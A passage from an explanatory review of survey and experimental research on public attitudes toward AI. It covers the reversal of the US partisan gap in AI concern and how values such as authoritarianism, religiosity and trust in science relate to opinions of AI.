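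Readers also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, but this result is less secure. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order, so the second set may have drawn more pessimistic answers regardless of the reading. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times. The task took an average of 38 minutes, and there was no later follow-up. A comparison by party would be nearly useless because, if the 97 readers resembled the full sample, only about 25 of them were Republicans or leaned Republican.

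Headlines alone can raise the same fears. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. Some saw five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, and others saw headlines about present harms or benefits, or none. The existential-threat headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

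Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that warnings about existential risk distract people from problems like bias and misinformation, as critics worry. In the second experiment, people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it didn't recur in the third experiment. The samples were balanced by ideology, but the results are averages across all participants, so they don't show whether the left and right reacted differently.

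### Making a risk feel personal

If facts about AI change people's beliefs more than their policy views, perhaps people need to feel that what they read could happen to them. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The As-If Machine*, using software that helps people write a story about their own future. The policies they studied were science funding and protecting satellites from cyberattack, so the results apply to AI opinion only by analogy.

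The science experiment had 1,007 American participants. Some spent about six minutes writing about their own 14-month wait for a specialist after funding cuts, others read an expert-written story about a girl cured of cancer, and the rest used the software to write about something unrelated. The satellite experiment had 894 participants and a similar design. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

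| Effect of writing a personal story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk feels, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

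Both risks came to feel closer by about the same amount, but only satellite security gained much support. Familiarity may explain some of the difference. People who knew little about science funding became more supportive of it, by 0.32 compared with reading a story and 0.21 compared with unrelated writing, while support among everyone else hardly moved. Support for satellite security rose whether or not people were familiar with the issue. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected larger effects for satellites because the issue is less polarized. They used party quotas in recruitment but mainly compared people by familiarity, so their main comparison doesn't show whether Democrats and Republicans responded differently.

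Familiarity mattered in a similar way at a public event on AI's existential risk at Harvard. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median estimate of the risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 percent, and people already familiar with the subject changed their views less. The audience for such a talk is hardly typical, but both results fit the idea that information has more effect on people who haven't already heard the arguments. That may be why a paragraph about electricity had such a large effect on the opinions of Brodeur's participants. On average, they used chatbots at least once or twice a week but rated their knowledge of AI and the environment only about halfway up the scale.

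### Whether information divides people by their values

Cultural cognition predicts that people with different values will disagree more after learning the same balanced facts, as they did in Kahan's nanotechnology experiment. *What governs attitudes towards AI* draws on a survey of 3,524 American adults about six uses of AI. According to *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it linked individualism to more positive attitudes. The theory predicts a link in that direction, but the link could have arisen in many ways, and it doesn't show how an individualist and a communitarian would respond to the same article.

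The experiments on good news, bad news and alarming articles can't settle this either, because each text took one side, but they make it unlikely that large groups moved away from the view they read, at least on the environment. If a quarter of the people who read the bad news had become 10 points more optimistic, the rest would have needed to become about 42 points more pessimistic to produce the average drop of 29 points. The algorithmic-boss experiment comes closest to counting against the prediction, since skeptics and enthusiasts both moved toward the view in the text they read. However, it compared people by their prior opinion of AI rather than by their values.

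Two public datasets could be used to study this question further. Hou and colleagues recorded the party of the 718 people who read neutral explanations, so anyone could check whether Democrats and Republicans moved apart. Earlier work cited in *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* (2020) found that worldviews divide the most educated people. If attitudes toward AI follow that pattern, ideology should divide people who do well on a test of AI knowledge more than people who do badly. This could be tested with data from Tully and colleagues' sixth study, which recorded both ideology and test scores for 1,099 people.

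A proper test would measure people's values, then give a balanced text to one group and not to another. It would also need far more people than Kahan's experiment had. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. To detect a difference of that size between the text's effects on two equally large value groups, a study would need about four times as many people, or roughly 3,150 in all.

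If years of news about AI had worked like Kahan's two paragraphs, the opinions of Americans with different values should have diverged considerably by now. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026) calls AI "not a polarized issue" and describes attitudes similar to those in its 2022 report. This is only weak evidence against that prediction, because news coverage is not a controlled experiment and because polarization usually means a gap between parties, and party is only a rough measure of values.

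## How the party divide on AI reversed in the United States

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2021, but by June 2026 this had reversed, based on responses to Pew's long-running question about AI in daily life. The table gives the percentage of each party's supporters who were more concerned than excited, including independents who lean toward that party.

| | 2021 | 2023 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
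|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | about 46 | 59 | 50 | 49 |
| Democrats | 31 | 46 | 51 | 56 |
| More concerned party | Republicans by about 15 | Republicans by 13 | Democrats by 1 | Democrats by 7 |

Most of the figures up to 2025 come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, by Anderson and Bishop (2025) of Pew. The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate based on Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), which put the gap at about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023. Pew's own figures imply a gap of 13 points for 2023. Roser gives the 2026 figures, which Pew published that September in *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs*. A rough calculation puts the margin of error for the 2026 gap at 3.6 points, so the seven-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

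Since 2023, concern about AI has fallen ten points among Republicans and risen ten points among Democrats, which helps explain why the national figure has stayed flat. Nine points of the Republican decline had occurred by June 2025, while Democratic concern rose five points before that date and five after it. Any explanation therefore has to cover both why Republican concern fell fairly early and why Democratic concern kept rising after Republican concern had leveled off.

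The 13-point rise in concern among adults under 30, who lean Democratic, accounts for a little of the 20-point swing between the parties. If under-30s make up 25 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans, for example, their increased concern would add only 1.3 points to the gap. People changing party could also have contributed. If AI enthusiasts became Republicans during those years, Republican concern would have fallen without anyone changing their mind about AI.

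### Confidence in whoever governs

The parties reversed even more sharply on confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. The figures below, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), are the percentages with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans 2024 | Republicans 2026 | Democrats 2024 | Democrats 2026 |
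|---|---|---|---|---|
| The U.S. government to regulate AI effectively | 70 | 61 | 54 | 74 |
| U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60 | 53 | 59 | 65 |

Republicans became more confident than Democrats in US regulation of AI soon after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025. This fits the theory that people simply distrust a government run by the other party. In a survey that March, Anderson and Bishop report, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 54 percent of Democrats and a third of Republicans. The theory also predicts another reversal if a Democrat wins the presidency.

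This explanation works less well for companies, because the election didn't change who runs OpenAI. Yet the party gap in confidence in AI companies went from one point to 12 points in the other direction, a swing of 13 points, compared with 29 for the government.

The theory also doesn't easily explain general concern about AI. Distrust of the government could increase that concern, since AI is more alarming if nobody competent is in charge of it. But a change of president should then cause a single jump, and Democratic concern rose another five points between June 2025 and June 2026 under the same president.

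### A president who wants AI built faster

According to The Washington Times (2026), Trump's second administration has favored deregulation, new infrastructure and competition with other countries on AI. If Republicans follow Trump's lead, they should have warmed to AI once he took that position, and warmed further as he promoted it. Democrats might react the other way, becoming more suspicious of AI because he approves of it.

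Republican concern about AI fell between 2023 and 2025, which is consistent with Republicans taking a cue from Trump. However, the two surveys were almost two years apart and Trump had been back in office for only five months by the second, so much of the fall may have come before he could have caused it. The next twelve months are a better test. The White House published an AI Action Plan opposing regulation in the summer of 2025, and over the year Republican concern fell by one point while Democratic concern rose by five. If the president's position was a cue, it seems to have influenced his opponents more than his supporters.

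His supporters didn't adopt his policy either. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from around the time of the Action Plan in which majorities of both parties favored five proposals in Congress to regulate AI. Respondents had considered the argument that regulation would harm innovation and were receptive to it, but still favored regulation. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* found that Trump voters in Republican states preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm. The institute isn't neutral, and it calls the push for faster development "a political loser for Republicans", but its result agrees with Maryland's.

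This may be a weak test of cues, because Republican leaders disagree about regulating AI, and a Republican voter who wants regulation can find plenty of leaders to agree with. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's attempt to override state AI laws and tried to pass an AI "bill of rights", POLITICO reported in 2026, and the administration told Republicans in Utah that it opposed their AI safety bill. Congress had already had a similar fight over Trump's 2025 spending and tax bill, which originally included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues. States that defied the ban would have lost federal broadband money. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

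At least among politicians, Democrats already favored regulating AI more than Republicans did before the reversal. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), based on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican officials were less supportive than Democratic officials of regulating AI in general and of specific measures such as checking hiring systems for bias. Republican voters were more worried about AI than Democratic voters in 2023, even though their party's officials were less willing to regulate it. The reversal brought Democratic voters' worries into line with what their party's politicians already wanted. Symbolic politics would predict something like this once people connect AI with older loyalties about business and government, but it doesn't explain why the change happened in 2025.

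### OpenAI, Anthropic and their bosses

Another possibility is that Democrats turned against technology industry leaders, some of whom had moved closer to Trump. Elon Musk, who owns X, worked in the Trump administration during the first months of 2025. If this is right, the gap should have opened around then and should be widest for companies that Democrats associate with the president.

The Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of the reputations of well-known American companies, partly supports this. According to The Washington Times, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The Republican lead also grew for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had a gap of only one point. Earlier in 2026, Trump and his defense secretary had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products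 because the company refused to let them be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

So Democrats don't seem to rate a company lower merely for making AI. But the poll didn't include Anthropic before 2026, so it can't show whether Trump's order changed the company's reputation in either party. Dislike of executives is also hard to distinguish from a party cue here, since both would lower OpenAI's standing among Democrats. The Washington Times adds that Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. That is hard to reconcile with another result it reports from the same poll, in which 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 44 percent of Republicans.

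One message test suggests that hostility to tech executives isn't behind liberals' worry about AI. The consultancy Engagious, in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), tried to persuade people to worry about catastrophic risks by citing warnings from Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found the message fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. If liberals' worry came from hostility to these men, citing them should have weakened the message. This is only modest evidence, because someone who dislikes Altman may still believe him when he admits that his own product is dangerous.

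### Who has the exposed jobs

Generative AI is best at office work, and Democrats do more of that work than Republicans. In the first version of *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) combined Gallup surveys of American workers with a score for how exposed each occupation is to language models. The score depends on how many of an occupation's tasks workers could do in half the time or less with a model. Tasks that also need extra software count half as much. Democrats averaged 0.465 and Republicans 0.443 in the spring of 2024. At the end of 2025, the averages were 0.459 and 0.433.

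A difference that small and steady can't by itself explain a reversal. Democrats presumably also had the more exposed jobs in 2023, when they were the less worried party. The argument is stronger if exposure started to matter only once AI became good enough to threaten office jobs. Fear of losing one's own job should then have grown faster among Democrats, and it eventually did. Over 2024 and 2025, 14.1 percent of Democrats and 13.1 percent of Republicans thought technology or AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bloom and Makridis report in their revised version that a gap of 4.2 points had appeared by early 2026. Exposure might have contributed to the rise in Democratic concern after June 2025, but it doesn't explain why Republicans had become less worried by then.

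Even the late gap between the parties may not be due to differences in exposure to AI. Democrats use AI at work more often than Republicans, but Bloom and Makridis find no party difference in use once they hold education constant. They single out the gap in fear of losing one's job as the one that education and occupation don't explain. Other polls also suggest that fear doesn't closely follow exposure. YouGov (2026) found in May that 56 percent of people with family incomes under $50,000 worried about AI replacing jobs they relied on, compared with 47 percent of people with higher incomes, although better-paid occupations are generally more exposed. Poorer families also have less to fall back on. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Konduparty in June 2026, worry about someone in the household losing work to AI was similar across education levels, but 61 percent of Democrats were worried,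 compared with 47 percent of Republicans.

The party gap in that poll was 14 points, more than three times the one Bloom and Makridis found. The poll asked whether people worried about a job loss in their household, while the smaller gap was in whether people thought they were likely to lose their own job. Democrats may differ from Republicans more in how much the prospect bothers them than in how likely they think it is.

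Job exposure to AI could also affect the party divide through politicians. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that anxiety about job losses usually matters more in politics than the losses do. If the public comes to see AI as a threat to professionals in Democratic cities, Democratic leaders will have to respond to anxious voters, while Republican leaders can treat it as other people's problem. To a pollster, the resulting gap would look like voters taking cues from their party, even though it began with differences in the jobs people do. Brookings mapped exposure by county and found it concentrated in cities, but it is more cautious and warns against treating the political pattern as evidence of what people there believe.

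### Four sets of beliefs about the economy

Most people also have some idea of how AI will affect workers in general. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues argue that these ideas will determine whether politicians can exploit the issue. They surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians on topics such as consumer prices, product quality and jobs, and asked whether AI would complement workers or replace them. The study later appeared in *Public Opinion Quarterly*.

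Latent class analysis, which groups people by the overall pattern of their answers rather than by traits chosen in advance, such as age or income, produced four groups. "Complementers" expect AI to make workers more capable, "Substituters" expect it to replace them, and "Uncertains" don't know what to expect. Descriptions of the fourth group, "Skeptics", differ. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes them as doubtful of AI's promised effects, whereas the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes them as lacking decisive views. The difference matters because only the first description attributes an opinion to them.

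Substituters were more likely to favor taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration. Complementers favored helping workers adapt, for example through retraining or wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost income when someone has to take a lower-paid job. According to the paper's abstract, the two groups' beliefs were also "polarizing voters along existing partisan lines".

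YouGov carried out the survey behind that last finding in November 2023, when Republicans were still the more worried party in Pew's figures. The reversal came later, so it can't have caused any party alignment that Borwein and colleagues found. The Substituters' policies don't belong to one party either, since limits on immigration appeal mostly to the right and taxes on automation mostly to the left. A politician from either party could campaign on the belief that AI replaces workers, which may be part of why worry about AI could move so easily from one party to the other.

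Dolan (2026) goes beyond the study's evidence in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, writing that voters who apply their party's ideas to a new technology tend to adopt the views of their chosen leaders. A single survey can't show this, since people might equally pick a party because they fear for their jobs. The parties also agree on some remedies. Northeastern Global News reports that retraining was by far the most popular response to job losses from AI, with support in both parties, in research by Magistro and colleagues, also with 6,000 Americans and Canadians.

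Magistro is now running a follow-up to find out how the beliefs change, surveying 2,000 Americans in each of four rounds over 18 months and comparing the parties. If Democrats have become Substituters since 2023 while Republicans have become Complementers, beliefs about work would be a plausible explanation for the reversal. If the groups look the same as before, the reversal has some other cause.

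### Attaching a party to AI at random

An experiment could separate the effect of a cue from everything else that happened after Trump's return, which trends can't do. Researchers would describe the same AI policy to all respondents, tell a randomly chosen half that Trump supports it and the other half that a leading Democrat does, and compare their answers.

The Institute for Family Studies came close to testing this when it compared voters' agreement with three statements about AI. Voters agreed more with Pope Leo XIV and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, than with the technology investor Marc Andreessen. But each man's statement was different, so voters may have been reacting to the statements rather than the speakers.

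*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) randomly assigned people to read about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates. It tested whether partisans excuse misconduct by their own side, not whether they follow their leaders on AI policy. A Republican could condemn a faked campaign video and still oppose regulating AI companies.

One group in that study, of 1,477 people, was evidently Republican, since its members rated the Republican Party 5.4 out of 7 on average and the Democratic Party 2.45. In this group, 41 percent agreed that the development, training and use of powerful AI systems should be paused immediately. Reading about deception may have raised that figure, but the result still shows how far many Republicans were from Trump's later position.

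A newer experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, was due to run from August 21 to November 1, 2026. Participants reflect on one of several identities, such as their economic identity, and then divide $100 among four organizations working on different effects of AI. The experiment tests whether people judge AI differently depending on which group they have in mind, and it does not involve party leaders.

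### How polarized Americans are

Wisconsin researchers call AI "not a polarized issue," and they have good evidence that this was true in October 2025. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) report that 48.7 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans saw AI as a high risk to society, while 27 and 29 percent, respectively, expected large benefits. More Democrats than Republicans supported federal funding for AI research (54 versus 45 percent), but that gap may reflect their views on federal spending or on science more than on AI.

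The Wisconsin survey took place four months after Pew found the parties equally concerned and eight months before Pew found Democrats seven points more concerned. Its figures therefore agree with Pew's, but they describe the parties at about the time the divide was reversing.

Polls from 2026 show wider gaps. In YouGov's May survey, 59 percent of Democrats and 46 percent of Republicans were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects. In September, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Because the questions were different, these results don't show that the gap grew from 13 to 24 points over the summer. The September question counts only people with a strong view, and the parties may differ more in how strongly they worry than in whether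 they worry.

Few Republicans have become enthusiastic about AI. In 2026, 49 percent of Republicans told Pew they were mainly concerned, and only about one in ten people in each party said they were more excited than concerned. In October, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), a figure that would be hard to reach without many Republicans. The parties' supporters mostly share a worry about AI and differ over how serious it is and whom to trust with it, whereas on abortion or gun control they mostly want opposite things.

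NBC News' *Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits* (2026) reported in March that many voters thought neither Democrats nor Republicans were handling AI policy well. In a survey by the pollster David Shor, AI ranked 29th among the issues Americans considered important, according to a comment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026). People who rarely think about an issue have less reason to learn their party's position on it, and leaders of both parties still have room to change their positions on AI.

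## Authoritarianism, trust in science and other general outlooks

Because party is only a rough guide to worldview, researchers also measure general outlooks such as authoritarianism, religiosity and trust in science. Optimism about science predicts a favorable opinion of AI fairly well in most countries. The other outlooks are mostly weakly linked to opinion, and the direction of the link sometimes varies by country or by use of AI.

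### Order and hierarchy

Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for order, tradition and obedience to authority. Researchers measure it by how strongly people agree with statements such as "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important values children should learn", an item from *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity*. Social dominance orientation is a preference for hierarchy between social groups. The same study measures it with statements such as "It's ok if some groups have more of a chance in life than others".

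*An Exploration of the Differential Effects of Parents' Authoritarianism Dimensions* summarizes a theory in which people who see the world as dangerous tend toward authoritarianism because they want security and control. In the same theory, people who see the world as a ruthless competition tend toward social dominance.

Neither outlook gives a clear prediction about attitudes toward AI. An authoritarian might dislike a chatbot that will answer any question a child types, yet like a camera that recognizes wanted criminals. Someone high in social dominance might welcome a tool that gives them an advantage, or resent one that lets everybody write as well as a lawyer. Asbrock, Mayerl and colleagues (2022), in *'AI Takeover… doesn’t sound that bad!'*, found similar ambivalence among 1,027 Germans surveyed online about AI in general. Authoritarians were much more favorable to AI in surveillance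 and slightly more favorable to it in self-driving cars, but authoritarianism had no significant overall link with views of AI in robots.

### ChatGPT in Serbia and Germany

*Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* (Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys of attitudes toward ChatGPT. In the larger one, 472 adults in Serbia rated how far they saw ChatGPT as a personal assistant, a learning tool, a risk to people's thinking and a danger to humanity. Jovančević and colleagues conclude that authoritarianism and social dominance were associated with more negative attitudes among men and more positive ones among women.

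The detailed results support only part of this. Each figure below is the difference in attitude, in standard deviations, associated with scoring one standard deviation higher on the outlook. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Outlook | Attitude | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | Favorable to AI in general | −0.21 | (−0.04) |
| Authoritarianism | ChatGPT harms people's thinking | 0.32 | (0.09) |
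| Authoritarianism | ChatGPT is a danger to humanity | (0.09) | 0.13 |
| Social dominance | Favorable to AI in general | (0.17) | 0.16 |
| Social dominance | ChatGPT harms people's thinking | 0.22 | −0.11 |

Authoritarian men were more negative about AI than other men. But authoritarian women were no more favorable to AI than other women, and they were slightly more likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. The results for social dominance come closer to the reversal between men and women that Jovančević and colleagues describe, but only on whether ChatGPT harms thinking. On AI in general, men and women high in social dominance were about equally favorable. The result for men just missed significance, mainly because the sample had only about 130 men, compared with 340 women.

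Jovančević and colleagues didn't test whether the differences between men and women were larger than chance would produce. A rough calculation from their p-values suggests that the reversal on social dominance was not due to chance, but that the difference in how authoritarianism related to general attitudes could be. However, if their first model linked every predictor to every attitude, as they say, it had 228 links (19 predictors, six attitudes and two sexes). About 11 of those would look significant by chance alone, and the final model has 24 significant links.

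One result bears on the idea that worldview divides knowledgeable people the most. The published figures imply that authoritarianism went with a less favorable view of AI in general among Serbian women who scored high on a test of AI literacy (about −0.24), but with a somewhat more favorable view among those who scored low (about 0.16). The test had only four questions, though, and men showed no such pattern on the same measure.

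The second survey, of 112 Germans and 117 Serbs, gives little reason to expect the contrast between men and women to replicate. In its Serbian sample, neither authoritarianism nor social dominance was significantly linked to any attitude. This is only weak evidence against the first survey's results. If they were right, the link between authoritarianism and the belief that ChatGPT harms thinking should have been about 0.16 in a sample with that many women, and a link that small would fail to reach significance more often than not with 117 people. The main analysis also combined men and women, so opposite links for social dominance would have partly canceled out.

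Among the Germans, authoritarianism was associated with negative attitudes to AI in general (0.25) and with the belief that ChatGPT harms thinking (0.22), but also with seeing it as a useful learning tool (0.22). People high in social dominance were less likely to see it as a good personal assistant (−0.23). The link between authoritarianism and worry about people's thinking is probably the most likely to hold up, since it appeared among both Serbian men and Germans. The reversal on social dominance looks much less secure because it depends on a three-question scale whose answers were only loosely related.

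The German respondents were more favorable to AI than the Serbian respondents by about 0.8 standard deviations. This gap is not good evidence of a national difference, because Jovančević and colleagues recruited through social media and survey websites, and the two samples differed in gender and education. Men made up 61 percent of the German sample but only 27 percent of the Serbian one, and the Germans were better educated.

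### Optimism about science and caution about technology

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) compared several outlooks with chatbot use among 1,330 American adults surveyed in May 2024. The sample came from an online panel and matched the census on traits such as age and education, but it was not random.

The researchers measured trust in science by asking whether science can overcome almost any problem or mostly replaces old problems with new ones. They also asked about the precautionary principle, the idea that developers should establish that a technology is safe before going ahead. For this, they used the statement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. A third question was whether "the innovators of Silicon Valley" should have the freedom to innovate.

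The table shows how these answers related to two opinions, each measured on a seven-point scale. "Concern" is average worry about eight possible outcomes of AI, from faked election recordings to robot kittens that teach children to read. For chatbot use and gender, the table compares two groups. The outlooks were measured on seven-point scales, so for these it compares people three points apart, or half the scale. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

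| Difference between two people | Concern | Support for developing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Has used a tool such as ChatGPT | −0.26 | +0.86 |
| Three points more trust in science | −0.51 | +0.66 |
| Three points more precaution | +0.66 | −0.21 |
| Three points more support for Silicon Valley's freedom | −0.51 | +1.14 |
| Woman rather than man | +0.27 | −0.36 |
| Three points more religious | +0.24 | (−0.03) |
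| Republican rather than neither party | (+0.03) | (+0.08) |
| Democrat rather than neither party | (−0.01) | (+0.05) |

Chatbot use is one of the strongest predictors of support for developing AI but one of the weaker predictors of concern about particular outcomes, much as in the later Annenberg survey. In the table, caution is linked fairly strongly to concern but weakly to support.

People could describe their chatbot use with one of five answers from "never" to "daily", but the published estimates seem to compare users with non-users. If Palm and colleagues used all five answers instead, the gap between people who never used a chatbot and those who used one daily would be four times the published estimate.

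A bigger problem is that two of the three outlooks aren't very general. The questions on precaution and on Silicon Valley both mention AI, so the answers partly restate the opinion they are supposed to explain. For example, someone who opposes further AI development will naturally want scientists to hold back new AI applications. Only the question about science measures something a person could have believed before hearing of AI, and it measures optimism about science more than trust in scientists.

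Party made almost no difference, but this was before the parties swapped positions on AI. The comparison also controls for outlooks on which the parties may differ, so it can't show that Democrats and Republicans had the same opinions overall.

The link with optimism about science extends beyond the United States. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analyzed World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, where fieldwork began in 2024 or 2025. The survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and 57 percent of those who picked a side said good. Flanders and Nungsari trained a model to predict each person's answer from their answers to other questions. The strongest predictor was whether people thought science and technology make the world better or worse.

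Given one person who thought AI was good and one who thought it was bad, the model correctly identified which was which about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Without the science question, which was the best predictor, the figure was still about 75 percent, so that question added only a little to the predictive power of the other answers combined.

Flanders and Nungsari argue that opinions of AI are distinct from opinions of science, since AI raises particular worries about surveillance, jobs and machines making decisions. That is true, but AI is now so prominent that someone's opinion of it could easily influence what they say about technology in general.

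The link also varies a lot between countries. In ten mostly secular and liberal countries, including the United States, Japan and Sweden, people one standard deviation more optimistic about science were 14 percentage points more likely to think AI was good for humanity. In ten countries with more mixed values, such as Kenya, Peru and Malaysia, the difference was 8 points. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, there was no clear link.

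### Religion

Researchers usually measure religiosity by asking people how religious they are. Religiosity might matter partly because religious people may object to machines taking over roles they think belong to humans or to God. Findings are mixed on whether it makes people more negative about AI. Palm and colleagues found that religious Americans were more concerned about AI's possible outcomes but no less supportive of developing it. They cite a study of Polish students in which strongly religious people were more afraid of AI, and another study in which thinking about God made people more willing to accept an AI system's recommendations.

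Comparisons between countries can mislead when they leave out people who had never heard of AI. In the four religious countries where optimism about science had no clear link with opinion of AI, an average of 66 percent of people who picked a side said AI was good for humanity, compared with 61 percent in the secular group and 57 percent in the mixed one. These figures exclude people who had never heard of AI, about 18 percent of those who gave an answer in the religious countries and 6 percent in the secular ones. Including them lowers the favorable share to roughly 54 percent in the religious countries and 57 percent in the secular ones.

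Flanders and Nungsari also sorted people from all 24 countries into 11 groups by values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. The least favorable group (49 percent) was religious and traditional about family life. But three other religious groups were at about 60 percent, close to the most favorable group (62 percent), which was secular and individualist. A second secular group, open to immigration and very liberal about personal choices, was at 54 percent. Whether people are religious is therefore a poor guide to what they think of AI.

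Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, included religiousness, support for science and trust in institutions in a study of 20 economies. According to Flanders and Nungsari, Rice and Wu found mostly small effects for individual traits and meaningful differences between economies. This may be partly because the same trait indicates different things in different places. Being religious is common in Egypt but unusual in Sweden, where religious people may feel at odds with the rest of society. Cologna et al. (2025) found that the links between trust in scientists and conservatism, education and religiosity also vary between countries.

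### Equality and individual freedom

Kahan's theory of cultural cognition implies that egalitarians should be warier of AI than individualists. *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition* measures egalitarianism with statements such as "I support government programs to get rid of poverty", and individualism with statements such as "The government interferes too much in our everyday lives".

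Both values were important predictors of attitudes in the American survey reported in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, along with general risk aversion and skepticism about technology. In the World Values Survey, support for redistribution was associated with a less favorable view of AI among very secular and liberal people, many of them in Canada and Sweden. But the largest of the 11 groups, religious people with few resources who favored redistribution, mostly viewed AI favorably. Flanders and Nungsari suggest that egalitarians may like AI when they imagine it widening access to services and dislike it when they associate it with concentrated markets and lost jobs.

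### Trust in government, and an Israeli case

Trust in institutions could either raise or lower support for AI. People who trust their government may accept AI because they expect officials to control it, while people who distrust their government may like AI because they hope a machine would be fairer or more competent. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* (Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi, 2024) reports an early test, a survey of 703 Jewish Israelis conducted from April 3 to 5, 2023. At the time, a new right-wing government was trying to weaken the courts, and protests had spread across the country.

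On a scale from 1 to 6, support for using AI in government decisions averaged 3.14 among people in the center and on the left, whose side was out of power, and 2.85 among people on the right. Both averages were below the midpoint. People in the center and on the left feared harm to themselves or their families much more from the government's decisions (4.58) than from AI's (2.94). On the right, the two fears were almost equal, at 3.42 and 3.32.

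Some people seem to have preferred AI to a government they feared. That would suggest that the people on the center-left who most feared the government were the most supportive of AI, but Gur and colleagues found no significant link between this fear and support for AI after controlling for other answers. The closest result was that people who felt unable to influence politics were slightly more supportive. The analysis also controlled for how useful and legitimate people thought AI would be in government, which could have hidden an effect of fear that worked through those beliefs.

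The center-left was also readier to adopt new technology, which could explain the gap even if views of the government played no part. Gur and colleagues accept that they can't separate ideology from people's views of the government at the time. Asking the same questions in Israel under a left-wing government would help, since the gap should reverse if it depends on who is in power.

In earlier studies cited by Gur and colleagues, the political divide varied by application. Conservatives viewed automated decisions by government more favorably than liberals did in one study, while liberals viewed AI in policing more favorably in another. Religion also mattered in Israel, but only on the right, where secular people supported AI in government more than religious people with otherwise similar answers did.

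Populism, the belief that a corrupt elite rules at the expense of ordinary people, usually involves distrust of both experts and politicians. Populists who mainly distrust experts may view AI differently from those who mainly distrust politicians. In the World Values Survey, people who were comfortable with experts making decisions were more favorable to AI, while people with more confidence in the government were sometimes less favorable in models that controlled for other answers. This evidence is indirect, because neither question measures populism itself.

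Trust in government was a weak predictor of support for regulation in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, and high income was at least five times as strong.

### How much these outlooks explain

Based on a calculation from the published averages, whether Israelis were on the right or the center-left accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in their support for AI in government that spring, compared with about 30 percent of the variation in how warmly they felt toward the government itself.

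In the larger Serbian survey, gender and authoritarianism both explained little of the variation in the belief that ChatGPT harms people's thinking. Gender accounted for roughly 2.5 percent, and authoritarianism for perhaps 10 percent among men and less than 1 percent among women. Optimism about science was regularly among the ten best predictors in 20 of the 24 countries in the World Values Survey. Gender was regularly in the top ten in five countries, and year of birth in four.

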